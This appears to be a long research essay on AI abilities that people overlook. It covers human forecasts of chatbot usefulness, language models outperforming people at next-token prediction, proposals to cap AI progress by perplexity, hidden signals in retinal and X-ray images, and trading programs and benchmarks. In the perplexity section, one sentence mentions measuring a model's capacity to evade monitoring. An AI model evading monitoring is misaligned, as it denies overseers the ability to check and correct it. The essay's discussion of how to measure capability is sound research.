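If people project human difficulty onto AI, they should be especially likely to overrate it at work that humans find easy. The nearest recent evidence is in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier versions, people with the chatbot took 70 seconds, compared with 60 for people without it.

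People lost most of the time writing prompts and reading replies, so the result doesn't mean that the chatbot was bad at the tasks. They overrated how useful it would be to them, which is different from overrating what it can do. Experience didn't correct this either. Those who had just used the chatbot were more likely to choose it for the next tasks and to believe that it was saving them time. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) asked people how confident they felt before and after recreating an image with a chatbot, and similarly concludes that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the system's performance.

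In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers rated AI somewhat higher than the American public did on whether it could compose a top-40 song, with average answers of 1.87 and 1.75 on a two-point scale. This fits the idea that the public underrates AI, but it's weak evidence, because the researchers could equally be overrating it. To tell which group is closer to the truth, a survey like this would have to be combined with a study measuring how well AI actually performs.

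### What projection implies for tedious, fast and unreadable work

These experiments give good evidence that people predict AI performance from how hard a task is for humans, and weaker evidence about how much this changes their behaviour. They don't support the claim that people generally underrate AI. People's average prediction for ChatGPT was about right in the mathematics experiment, and participants in Kelly and colleagues' study rated AI too highly.

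Tedious work is often easy for people, at least one item at a time. People who project human difficulty onto AI would therefore expect AI to do it well, while the selection argument about Moravec's paradox implies the opposite. Projection and the skewed choice of tasks could partly cancel out, but no experiment has compared them.

People can expect a machine to be competent without noticing that it is superhuman. Success on an easy problem does little to raise their opinion of an AI, so ten thousand well-judged orders for tinned soup might impress them less than one difficult proof. This could happen even before the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The soup comparison is an inference, because Dreyfuss and Raux measured how much one easy success raises expectations, and in their longer delegation experiment the AI failed a third of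 the easy problems, so nobody saw a long, unbroken record of easy successes.

Projection predicts that people will at first expect too little of AI in unreadable work such as protein design, which people can't do by intuition, and then overreact to news of a success. It makes no clear prediction about speed, because work can be very fast without any single step being hard.

None of the experiments varied how tedious, fast or readable the AI's work was. They also removed one of the main ways a performance might go unnoticed, which is that outside a laboratory nobody has to look at it. The researchers showed participants the AI's answers and usually told them whether each one was right.

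### An experiment that would test the claim directly

An experiment could use a simulated wholesale business in which an AI orders stock. A hundred experienced managers would first run the same business. The researchers would then build a strong AI that earns 20% more than the best manager, and a weak one that earns 20% less. Participants would examine a record of one AI's orders and the sales that followed, and predict how its profit next season would compare with the best manager's. They would earn more for accurate predictions.

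The record would come in different versions, while the AI's underlying decisions and profit stayed the same.

| What varies | Open version | Obscure version |
|---|---|---|
| Tedium | 300 orders for varied goods | 300 orders for tinned soup |
| Speed | Participants step through at their own pace | The whole season flashes past in a second |
| Legibility | Plain names and quantities | Codes that participants can't read |

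Combining these options gives eight versions, and testing each with a strong and a weak AI would require 16 groups. With 100 people per group, the experiment would need 1,600 participants, fewer than Yu and colleagues recruited. The researchers would tell every participant how well the managers had done, so that all had the same information about how hard the job is for people. Participants could stop looking at the record whenever they liked, and the researchers would note how much of it they examined. If boredom hides good performance, people should stop looking at the soup orders sooner and make worse predictions as a result.

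The weak AI is needed to tell bias from ignorance. Suppose people who see the open version predict that the strong AI will earn 15% more than the best manager and the weak one 15% less. If people who see the unreadable version predict 5% more and 5% less, hiding the work has made them underrate the strong AI and overrate the weak one by the same amount, which suggests ignorance. If they predict 5% more and 15% less, hiding the work has made them underrate only the strong AI, which suggests the bias that must exist if the claim about unnoticed ability is true.

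Half of each group should also see the AI's profit for the past season. If that half judged the strong AI equally well in all eight versions, publishing an outcome measure would be enough to overcome tedium, speed and illegibility, at least among people who had a reason to read it. The researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with a different kind of work. They would also need to test professional stock managers as well as the public, because specialists may know which figures to look for.

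## Abilities found only when someone measured them

Language models were better than people at guessing the next small piece of a text for several years before researchers made a careful comparison. The models spend most of their training practising this task. Developers constantly measured the models' scores, but hardly anyone measured people's, and a widely quoted estimate put people well ahead.

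### Tokens and perplexity

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text "The cat sat on the", it assigns each token a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the training text, and adjusts the model to make that token more probable.

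The simplest score is accuracy, or how often the model's most likely token is the right one. Perplexity uses more of the prediction, namely the probability the model gave the right token. If that probability is p, the loss on the token is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and 3 bits for 1/8. Perplexity is 2^L, where L is the average loss, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

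Perplexity heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose two people predict which of two tokens comes next, and both are right 60% of the time. One always gives their chosen token a 60% chance and gets a perplexity of 2.0. The other always gives theirs a 99% chance and gets a perplexity of 6.3.

### Sixty people against the models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues set up a website where people did the task language models are trained on (*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, 2022). Players saw the start of a random web text, guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the token after it. The 60 players were paid $30 an hour and were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of a Facebook group.

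The human players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, a leading model from 2020, got 56% on the same texts. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was more accurate than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took them roughly five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26% and 32%.

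Accuracy might overstate how well people do compared with the models, because the models learn to give good probabilities to all the tokens, not just to name the most likely one. But nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking people how likely they find the right token would reveal the answer. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed a second group of 54 people pairs of tokens, one of which was the true next token, and asked how likely each was to be the right one.

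These comparisons determine a probability. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", and the true one is "mat". Someone who thinks "sofa" is half as likely as "mat", and "floor" a quarter as likely, must give "mat" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

With a real vocabulary the sum has 50,000 terms, so the researchers estimated it from a sample. They used the smallest version of GPT-2 to draw about ten plausible alternatives for each text. They divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 would draw that token, which gave rarely drawn tokens more weight, and averaged the results. To discourage players from trying to spot which candidate came from a machine, the researchers weighted the rewards so that players scored best by reporting how likely they thought each token was in the text.

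The second group made 1,640 comparisons at 120 points in the texts and had a higher perplexity than the language models scored by the same method. Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that they had no good way to measure human perplexity precisely, but that it was high. A sample of ten alternatives tends to underestimate perplexity, because it misses unlikely tokens that a poor predictor rates too highly. When the researchers tested the method with about 40 alternatives on models whose perplexity they knew, the error was at most half a bit, much smaller than the gap between people and models.

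Other errors make the players look worse at prediction than they are. They could choose only among 11 answers between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. A person who predicts text well but states probabilities badly would get a poor score. The calculation also assumes that everyone would give the same probabilities for the same text, which can't be exactly true.

### The human score of 12

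The belief that people were better than language models at predicting text came largely from a 2020 presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which listed a perplexity of about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3 (lower is better). Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, who had not asked people to make any predictions.

Shen and colleagues had people rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), then scored each source of sentences by dividing its number of 3s by its number of 0s. They fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity for the language models they had, the best of which was small even for its time. They then extended the curve far beyond those models to the score of human-written text, which gave a perplexity of 12. A cubic curve can take almost any value outside the range of the data it was fitted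 to, so this figure means very little. The human and GPT-3 figures also came from different collections of text, though this mattered less.

OpenAI had published another figure for human performance, a perplexity of 1 to 2 on a test called LAMBADA, compared with 3 for GPT-3. It cited no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess. LAMBADA also tests only the prediction of single words that a reader can work out from a long passage, which is a small and unusual part of predicting text.

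Shen's method would be reasonable for finding out how human a model's writing seems, but it relied on the mistaken assumption that whoever writes better must also predict better. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign probabilities to everything that other people might have written, including names and facts the reader has never come across. GPT-2 could predict text well and still write worse than almost any adult. People normally see only a model's writing, and anyone who judged GPT-2 by that would have had no reason to suspect that it was better than they were at anything.

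Some specialists in language processing told the researchers they already took it for granted that the models were better, but the researchers had also seen people claim the opposite online.

### Whether the contest was fair

People don't read in tokens, so a player who thinks of the right word can still lose the point by choosing the wrong piece of it. The website accepted only valid tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of questions whose answer players couldn't enter, such as a line break. When they counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the accuracy gap narrowed considerably.

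Shlegeris and colleagues don't know how much of that narrowing came from removing awkward tokens. Keeping only whole words also removes many rare names, and models may know more names than people do. In the perplexity experiment, 84 of the 120 answers were whole words, and using only those didn't change the conclusion. The narrower gap still means the contrast between 29% and 56% exaggerates the difference in how well people and models predict language.

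Another objection is that the players were beginners. People call a Go program superhuman by comparing it with champions who have trained for years, and nobody has trained like that to guess tokens. The researchers replied that even dedicated players would probably lose to GPT-3, though they were less sure about GPT-2. After reviewers asked for more analysis, Roger called the original results slightly overstated but remained confident that people would lose badly to even the smallest models in practical use.

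The experiments don't establish that GPT-2 was superhuman by the strict definition, because the best possible human players never took part. The case is much stronger for GPT-3, which was almost twice as accurate as the average player, and stronger still for the far larger and better-trained models of 2026.

Some critics rejected the comparison altogether because a model receives tokens and outputs probabilities directly, while a person has to look at a screen, think and click. The brain may predict words better than its owner can report. This is a serious objection if the question is how well brains predict language, but not if the question is whether people or models give better predictions when asked. A pocket calculator also beats people at arithmetic, and nobody thinks its direct access to the numbers makes its answers less useful. But people need arithmetic done, whereas hardly anyone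 needs a list of probabilities for the next token.

Eye-tracking research suggests that predicting the next word is only part of what readers do. The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes a study of sentences such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Readers first assume that the hiker came across a dog, then have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". Language models predicted fairly well how long people would pause at an unexpected word if they kept reading forward, but greatly underestimated how long people would spend rereading. Readers spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, while the largest model prediction was 29 milliseconds.

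That study compared the models' predictions with readers' behaviour, so it doesn't show who is better at guessing the next word. But if understanding a sentence involves revising it as a whole, guessing one token after another tests only some of what people are good at. Beating people at it would then be poor evidence that a model understands text better than they do.

### A yardstick for limiting AI

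For years, hardly anyone except the people who build language models cared about perplexity. It entered public debate on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, so people should track progress in prediction. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to go past a limit until they have reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI does.

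OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with groundbreaking results in mathematics starting at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as saying that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". This is only a forecast, but Pachocki sees the models before almost anyone else.

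The scores have recently been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The data cover 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

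OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called for limits on how capable AI can become relative to people and described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

Perplexity is an awkward unit for measuring how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues found evidence that people are already worse at predicting text than models that could barely write a coherent page, so a human score wouldn't help developers decide where to set a limit. They would have to compare models with each other instead. Perplexity does avoid the ceiling of tests that people write and mark, because the right answer is whatever came next in the text. It must still have a floor, since no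 predictor can foresee everything a person will write, but nobody knows where that floor is.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own curve, and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he objected to relying on it to set a limit, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and gets rewards for doing well.

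Kaplan's examples are OpenAI models, and 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, so OpenAI's progress over that time came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

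Comparing different companies' models is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the word "unbelievable" equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/8. If one treats the word as a single token, its loss is 3 bits and its perplexity is 8. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its loss is 1 bit per token and its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but not differences in the test text.

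A company could also worsen its score on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so a single "zebra" in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI down.

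In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which is far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

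Kaplan's objections seem decisive against using perplexity alone. They are weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, because it includes other measurements and Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to add measures of the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each of these depends on someone thinking of the right thing to test.

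### Sex in a retina, race in an X-ray

Medical images contain information that specialists had missed despite decades of looking at them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, wanted to predict heart disease. They trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients and tested them on photographs from two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people.

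The networks could tell men from women from images of their retinas, with an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors didn't know that a person's sex could be determined from the retina. The correct answers came from patients' records rather than doctors' readings of the images, so this test largely avoids the label errors that can hide a superhuman result.

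Later work confirmed that AI can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but with lower accuracy on images from a new source. *Predicting sex from fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported an accuracy of 86.5% on images from the same source as the training data and 78.6% on images from elsewhere.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then tried to find out which features the networks were using. They studied maps of the parts of the image that influenced a network's decisions, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in a new set of images, and five of those held up again in another. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. People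 could already see these differences in the images, but before learning about them, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart. After training they did much better.

How neural networks identify race from X-rays has been harder to explain. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that they could identify patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans, and 0.81 from mammograms. Clinical experts often can't do this from the same images.

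The researchers tested several obvious explanations, but none predicted race nearly as well as the networks did. Body mass index had an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases and breast density each had an AUC of 0.61. The networks also still worked when the researchers cropped, blurred or otherwise degraded the images, so the information isn't confined to one part of the body or one kind of detail.

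Some of the information that networks use to predict race from X-rays may not come from the body. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024), William Lotter showed that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects these predictions. If clinics that serve different communities use different machines or settings, a network can predict race partly by recognising the clinic. People still can't do this, but it is less remarkable than reading race from anatomy, and the ability may disappear in a hospital with other equipment.

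Doctors have little use for either ability, since a patient's sex and race are usually in the records. Predicting serious heart trouble would be useful, but the retinal networks did so with an AUC of 0.70, about the same as a standard risk calculator. Race recognition matters mainly because networks may use race as a shortcut in diagnosis, and developers can't guard against this if they don't know about it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks which encode more demographic information tend to diagnose some groups less accurately than others.

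Next-token prediction and these medical images show that machines can have abilities nobody suspected, but how common such abilities are is unclear, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising success than a failure. Rim, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported both in *Prediction of systemic biomarkers from retinal photographs*. They tried to predict 47 characteristics of the body from photographs of the retina, including height, muscle mass and many blood measurements, but could not predict 37 of them well. Retinal photographs are known to hold hidden information, yet most of what the researchers looked for either wasn't there or was beyond the networks they used.

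## Trading: too fast to see, and hard to tell from luck

Trading firms check their programs' results constantly, because a bad program loses them money. Outsiders have a much harder time judging how good the programs are. The fastest trades take millionths of a second and leave an incomplete public record, while a slower strategy can make money for years through luck or a rising market.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

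In the 1990s, people still handled most financial trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and some compete purely on speed. Suppose a bank is offering to sell shares at 100p when news from another market makes them worth 101p. Several firms' programs rush to buy at the old price, while the bank's program rushes to cancel the offer. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage. A change in the price of American stock futures in Chicago can set off these races worldwide within moments by making thousands of related prices out of date.

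For years, researchers couldn't count these races because they mostly relied on order-book data, which record every change to an exchange's list of offers to buy and sell. A failed attempt to buy doesn't change the list, and neither does a cancellation that arrives too late. The data therefore show one ordinary purchase and no sign that anyone else tried to make it.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem by studying the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message from 43 trading days in 2015. The exchange replies to each failed order or cancellation, so the 2.2 billion messages showed failed attempts as well as successful ones. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on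 the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

Shares in Britain's 100 largest listed companies averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, or 44% when the researchers allowed a longer gap between the messages. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's and won by chance, because the exchange's own computers vary slightly in how long they take.

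An average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain and, much less certainly, $5 billion across the world's stock markets. Before their study, the head of a lobby group for high-speed traders had called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", while the writer Michael Lewis had called the market "rigged". The results partly support both views. The races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of their trades, or 50p on £10,000, which few people would notice. But the researchers estimated that ending the races would cut one cost of trading, the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%.

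People in finance knew that fast trading existed, but it was too fast for them to see how much of it there was. The amount became clear once a regulator obtained records that people could study slowly.

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues looked for signs of fast trading in prices instead. The University of Miami's *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013) describes their study in *Scientific Reports*, which found 18,520 crashes and spikes lasting less than 1.5 seconds between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. These events became much more common at durations too short for people to react. Johnson's explanation was that many simple programs follow similar rules and so act on the same part of the market at once. The team built a model of this behaviour and rejected other causes, such as regulation and mistaken trades.

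The cause of these events is less certain than their number. A model that reproduces the pattern shows that crowds of programs could produce it, but other causes might too. A person can't react halfway through a half-second crash, but a person's large order could still start one. The events also aren't evidence of skill, since the programs involved may have lost money.

### Whether speed counts as skill

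No person could win one of these races, so the programs are superhuman at this task by the strict definition. According to the University of Miami, even a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that he is in trouble, which is at least 65,000 times the usual winning margin.

That tells us little about artificial intelligence. The opportunities in latency arbitrage are so obvious that firms compete mainly on speed, paying for microwave links and for computers close to the exchange. Johnson pointed out that the fastest programs are relatively simple, because simple rules take less time to run. A program that buys a share whenever a related price rises may be following a rule that an engineer wrote. Such a program would show very little competence by Millière and Rathkopf's test, which is whether a method works on new cases.

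Other kinds of automated trading depend on predictions that need to be right only slightly more than half the time. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying "We're right 50.75 percent of the time". The head of Virtu, a high-speed trading firm, said 51–52% of its trades were profitable.

Suppose a trading program makes equal bets and wins 51% of them. Nobody could spot an advantage that small by watching a few trades. Someone guessing by coin flip would win at least 51 out of 100 bets about 46% of the time, but at least 5,100 out of 10,000 only about 2% of the time. A program that makes 10,000 separate bets a day can therefore produce good evidence of skill in a day, while an investor who makes one such bet each quarter would need 2,500 years.

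Speed therefore makes skill easier to detect for a firm that has the records, though it also makes the trading impossible for anyone else to follow. Real bets vary in size and often win or lose together, so a firm would need more of them than this calculation suggests, but it would still learn whether it has skill far sooner than a slow investor would.

### An AI analyst sent back to 1990

Stock picking is slow enough for anyone to follow, and one AI system appears to have been much better at it than most professionals. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes a study in which Ed deHaan, a Stanford accounting professor, and three colleagues trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990, then tested it on the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. The model used 170 variables, all from public sources available to fund managers at the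 time.

The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies by a series of questions, such as whether a firm is above a certain size. Once a quarter, the AI analyst ranked stocks by predicted performance and replaced some of a fund's weaker holdings with similar stocks that ranked higher. It sold particularly bad holdings and put the money in an index fund, which follows the market. The researchers kept the fund's risk and number of stocks roughly the same, and reset the portfolio to the manager's real holdings before the next quarter.

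The managers had earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter in alpha, meaning returns above a suitable benchmark. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million. They improved the results of 93% of the funds over the period studied.

In McKenna's *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager*, deHaan said the gains were so large that their first reaction was "This is not real". He and his colleagues spent a year looking for a mistake in the data and the model but couldn't find one.

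The study was a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have done in the past. Its main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that no other investor in the simulation had the same tool. If rivals had used it too, they would have bought the same stocks and pushed up their prices, leaving less profit for everyone. Random forests came into use only around 2000, so for the first ten years of the simulation the AI analyst had a method that no real manager could have used.

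A backtest also can't show how its trades would have changed prices. This matters because the AI analyst replaced about half of the holdings every quarter, although deHaan described it as adjusting portfolios "around the edges". Hindsight can also bias a backtest, because researchers who choose variables and methods decades later may know which ones worked.

Some of the improvement came from dropping bad investments rather than finding brilliant ones. When the AI built its own portfolio, it did just as well but put an average of 42% of the money in index funds. Recognising that a stock isn't worth holding is a useful skill, but a less impressive one than you would assume from the headline figures.

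The AI analyst wasn't superhuman in the strict sense either, because its changes failed to improve about 230 of the 3,300 funds, or about 7%. DeHaan takes this as a sign that some managers have real skill. But some of those managers were probably lucky, since a few funds out of 3,300 would do very well by chance.

The study supports the idea that people leave valuable but tedious work undone. The researchers had expected the AI to rely on sophisticated measures, but it mostly used simple ones, such as company size and trading volume, and analysed them more thoroughly. Firms could have hired more analysts to do this, but that would have been expensive. DeHaan called the result "information hiding in plain sight". But this AI stock picker didn't exist in 1990, so the study shows what people could have gained from such a system, not that they had one and overlooked it.

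### Splitting a return into its parts

The AI analyst's results came from thousands of funds over 30 years, whereas most tests of language models as traders last only months. A good return over such a short time may come more from market conditions than from the model's skill. Suppose a portfolio gains 12% in a year when stocks as a whole gain 8%. If the manager favoured volatile stocks, and that preference alone added 6 percentage points because such stocks did well that year, then the manager's choice of particular stocks lost 2 points, even though the portfolio beat the market by 4.

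Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built this calculation into KTD-FIN, a test of AI trading. They write a portfolio's return on each day as

R = f + (x₁λ₁ + x₂λ₂ + … + x₉λ₉) + α

where f is the return common to all the stocks. Each x is how strongly the portfolio favours one of nine styles, such as stocks that have recently risen, and each λ is what that style earned on the day. The remainder, α, comes from choosing particular stocks. The researchers estimate f and the λs each day by comparing all the stocks in the market.

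Ten language models managed simulated portfolios of large Chinese companies' shares from January 2024 to April 2026. They received only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The researchers disguised company names and dates so that the models couldn't rely on memorized information. The results for five of the models, averaged over repeated runs, show how misleading a portfolio's overall return can be.

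| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

*Contribution of each part to the return over the whole period, in percentage points.*

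An investor who bought the whole index and held it would have made 36.9%, the same as GPT-5.5. Nine of the ten models lost money through their choice of stocks, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, gained too little from its choices to show clear skill. All ten benefited from the market and from the investment styles they favoured.

This method may understate the models' skill. A manager who correctly foresees that volatile stocks will do well deserves some credit, but the calculation counts the whole gain as style. Trading costs may also explain some of the losses, since the four models with the worst stock selection were also the four that traded most. The models also had no news or company accounts to read, so the test left out work that language models should be good at.

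Small programs trained specifically to predict stock prices did about as well as the language models, or better. Zhu and colleagues tried 18 of them, each trained on a single chip in between five minutes and about four hours. The best language model had a median return of 85% over repeated runs. One of the small programs returned 87%, and its portfolio never fell more than 7% below an earlier peak, while the language model's fell by as much as 24%. But these are total returns, so they may not reflect skill at choosing stocks. Some of the small programs did worse than the index, and the best of the 18 probably did well partly because of luck.

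### Language models with simulated and real money

Other trading tests of language models show how much the results depend on dates and markets. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large American stocks from March 3 to June 30, 2025. The best model earned 2.5%. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them would have earned 0.4%. In the paper's results, eight of the 13 models earned more than that, although its summary states that most models struggled to beat this strategy.

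Neither version is strong evidence about skill. Kimi-K2 beat the simple strategy by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 1.7 points. The simulation also ignored trading costs. When Chen and colleagues tried other dates, every model did worse than the simple strategy while the market fell from January to April, and better while it rose from May to August. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first.

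A model's returns can depend as much on the market as on the dates. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, tested 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. All 21 made simulated profits of 1.8% to 6.3% on American stocks. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections and interest-rate decisions, 17 lost money. GPT-4.1 earned the most on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket.

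The models' general ability was a poor guide to their trading results. Their scores on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, had a correlation of 0.05 with returns on stocks and −0.38 with returns on Polymarket.

However, the models weren't acting entirely at random. Yu, Li and You recalculated the returns as if each model had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier. On Polymarket this lowered returns by about 2%, so up-to-date decisions had some value. In the stock market, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

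The American company Nof1 went further and gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies. The contest, Alpha Arena, lasted just over two weeks and ended on November 3, 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max won with $12,231, DeepSeek finished with $10,489, and the other four lost between 42% and 59% of their money. GPT-5 came last with $4,126, though Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts its loss slightly higher, at 63%. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

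Two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck, even though using real money makes the test more realistic. With six traders in a volatile market, one may well finish 22% ahead without any skill. The heavy losses are also weak evidence about the models' general ability, because a few large bets on cryptocurrencies can ruin a trader quickly. Nof1 has since held another round. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on both seasons, says the aim is to observe how models behave with real money, not to promote a trading tool.

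The models in these tests are now out of date. Even those in KTD-FIN, the most recent of the four, date from spring 2026 or earlier. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a newer benchmark, released on November 2, 2026, that includes quantitative trading among its 11 fields. The best model scored 12% overall, but that score combines trading with fields as different as chip design and law, so it doesn't show how well the model trades.

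### Who knows how good the machines are

Trading firms are unlikely to overlook a program that makes them money, because they can see its profits and losses every day. But they have good reason to hide it from others. Suzie Noh, who worked on the AI analyst study, said that much of the AI analyst's advantage would disappear if every investor used it. A firm therefore loses money if it publishes an excellent strategy, though researchers can freely publish work on mediocre trading agents. The DESK's *ICMA 2026* (2026), a report on a conference in London, suggests that some firms may be trying to hide their use of AI.

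The best private AI trading systems are probably better than the public evidence suggests, because firms keep them secret, but secrecy can also hide failures. Firms have no reason to advertise programs that lost money, and firms that had a lucky year may be eager to talk about it. Without a firm's full trading record, outsiders can't tell whether a reported success came from skill.

Regulators can demand records that researchers can't get, as the British study shows. But several authorities had investigated high-speed trading before that study without broadly agreeing on what to do about it, partly because nobody had a good overall measure of latency arbitrage. Aquilina and colleagues believe theirs was the first study by academics, regulators or the industry to use an exchange's complete messages.

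People who evaluate general-purpose AI have mostly tested skills other than trading. Many of their finance benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions about company reports, and a model that answers well may still trade badly. Existing trading tests usually allow one set of decisions a day, so they leave out fast trading, where machines have their clearest advantage over people. Chatbots are far too slow to compete in that kind of trading.

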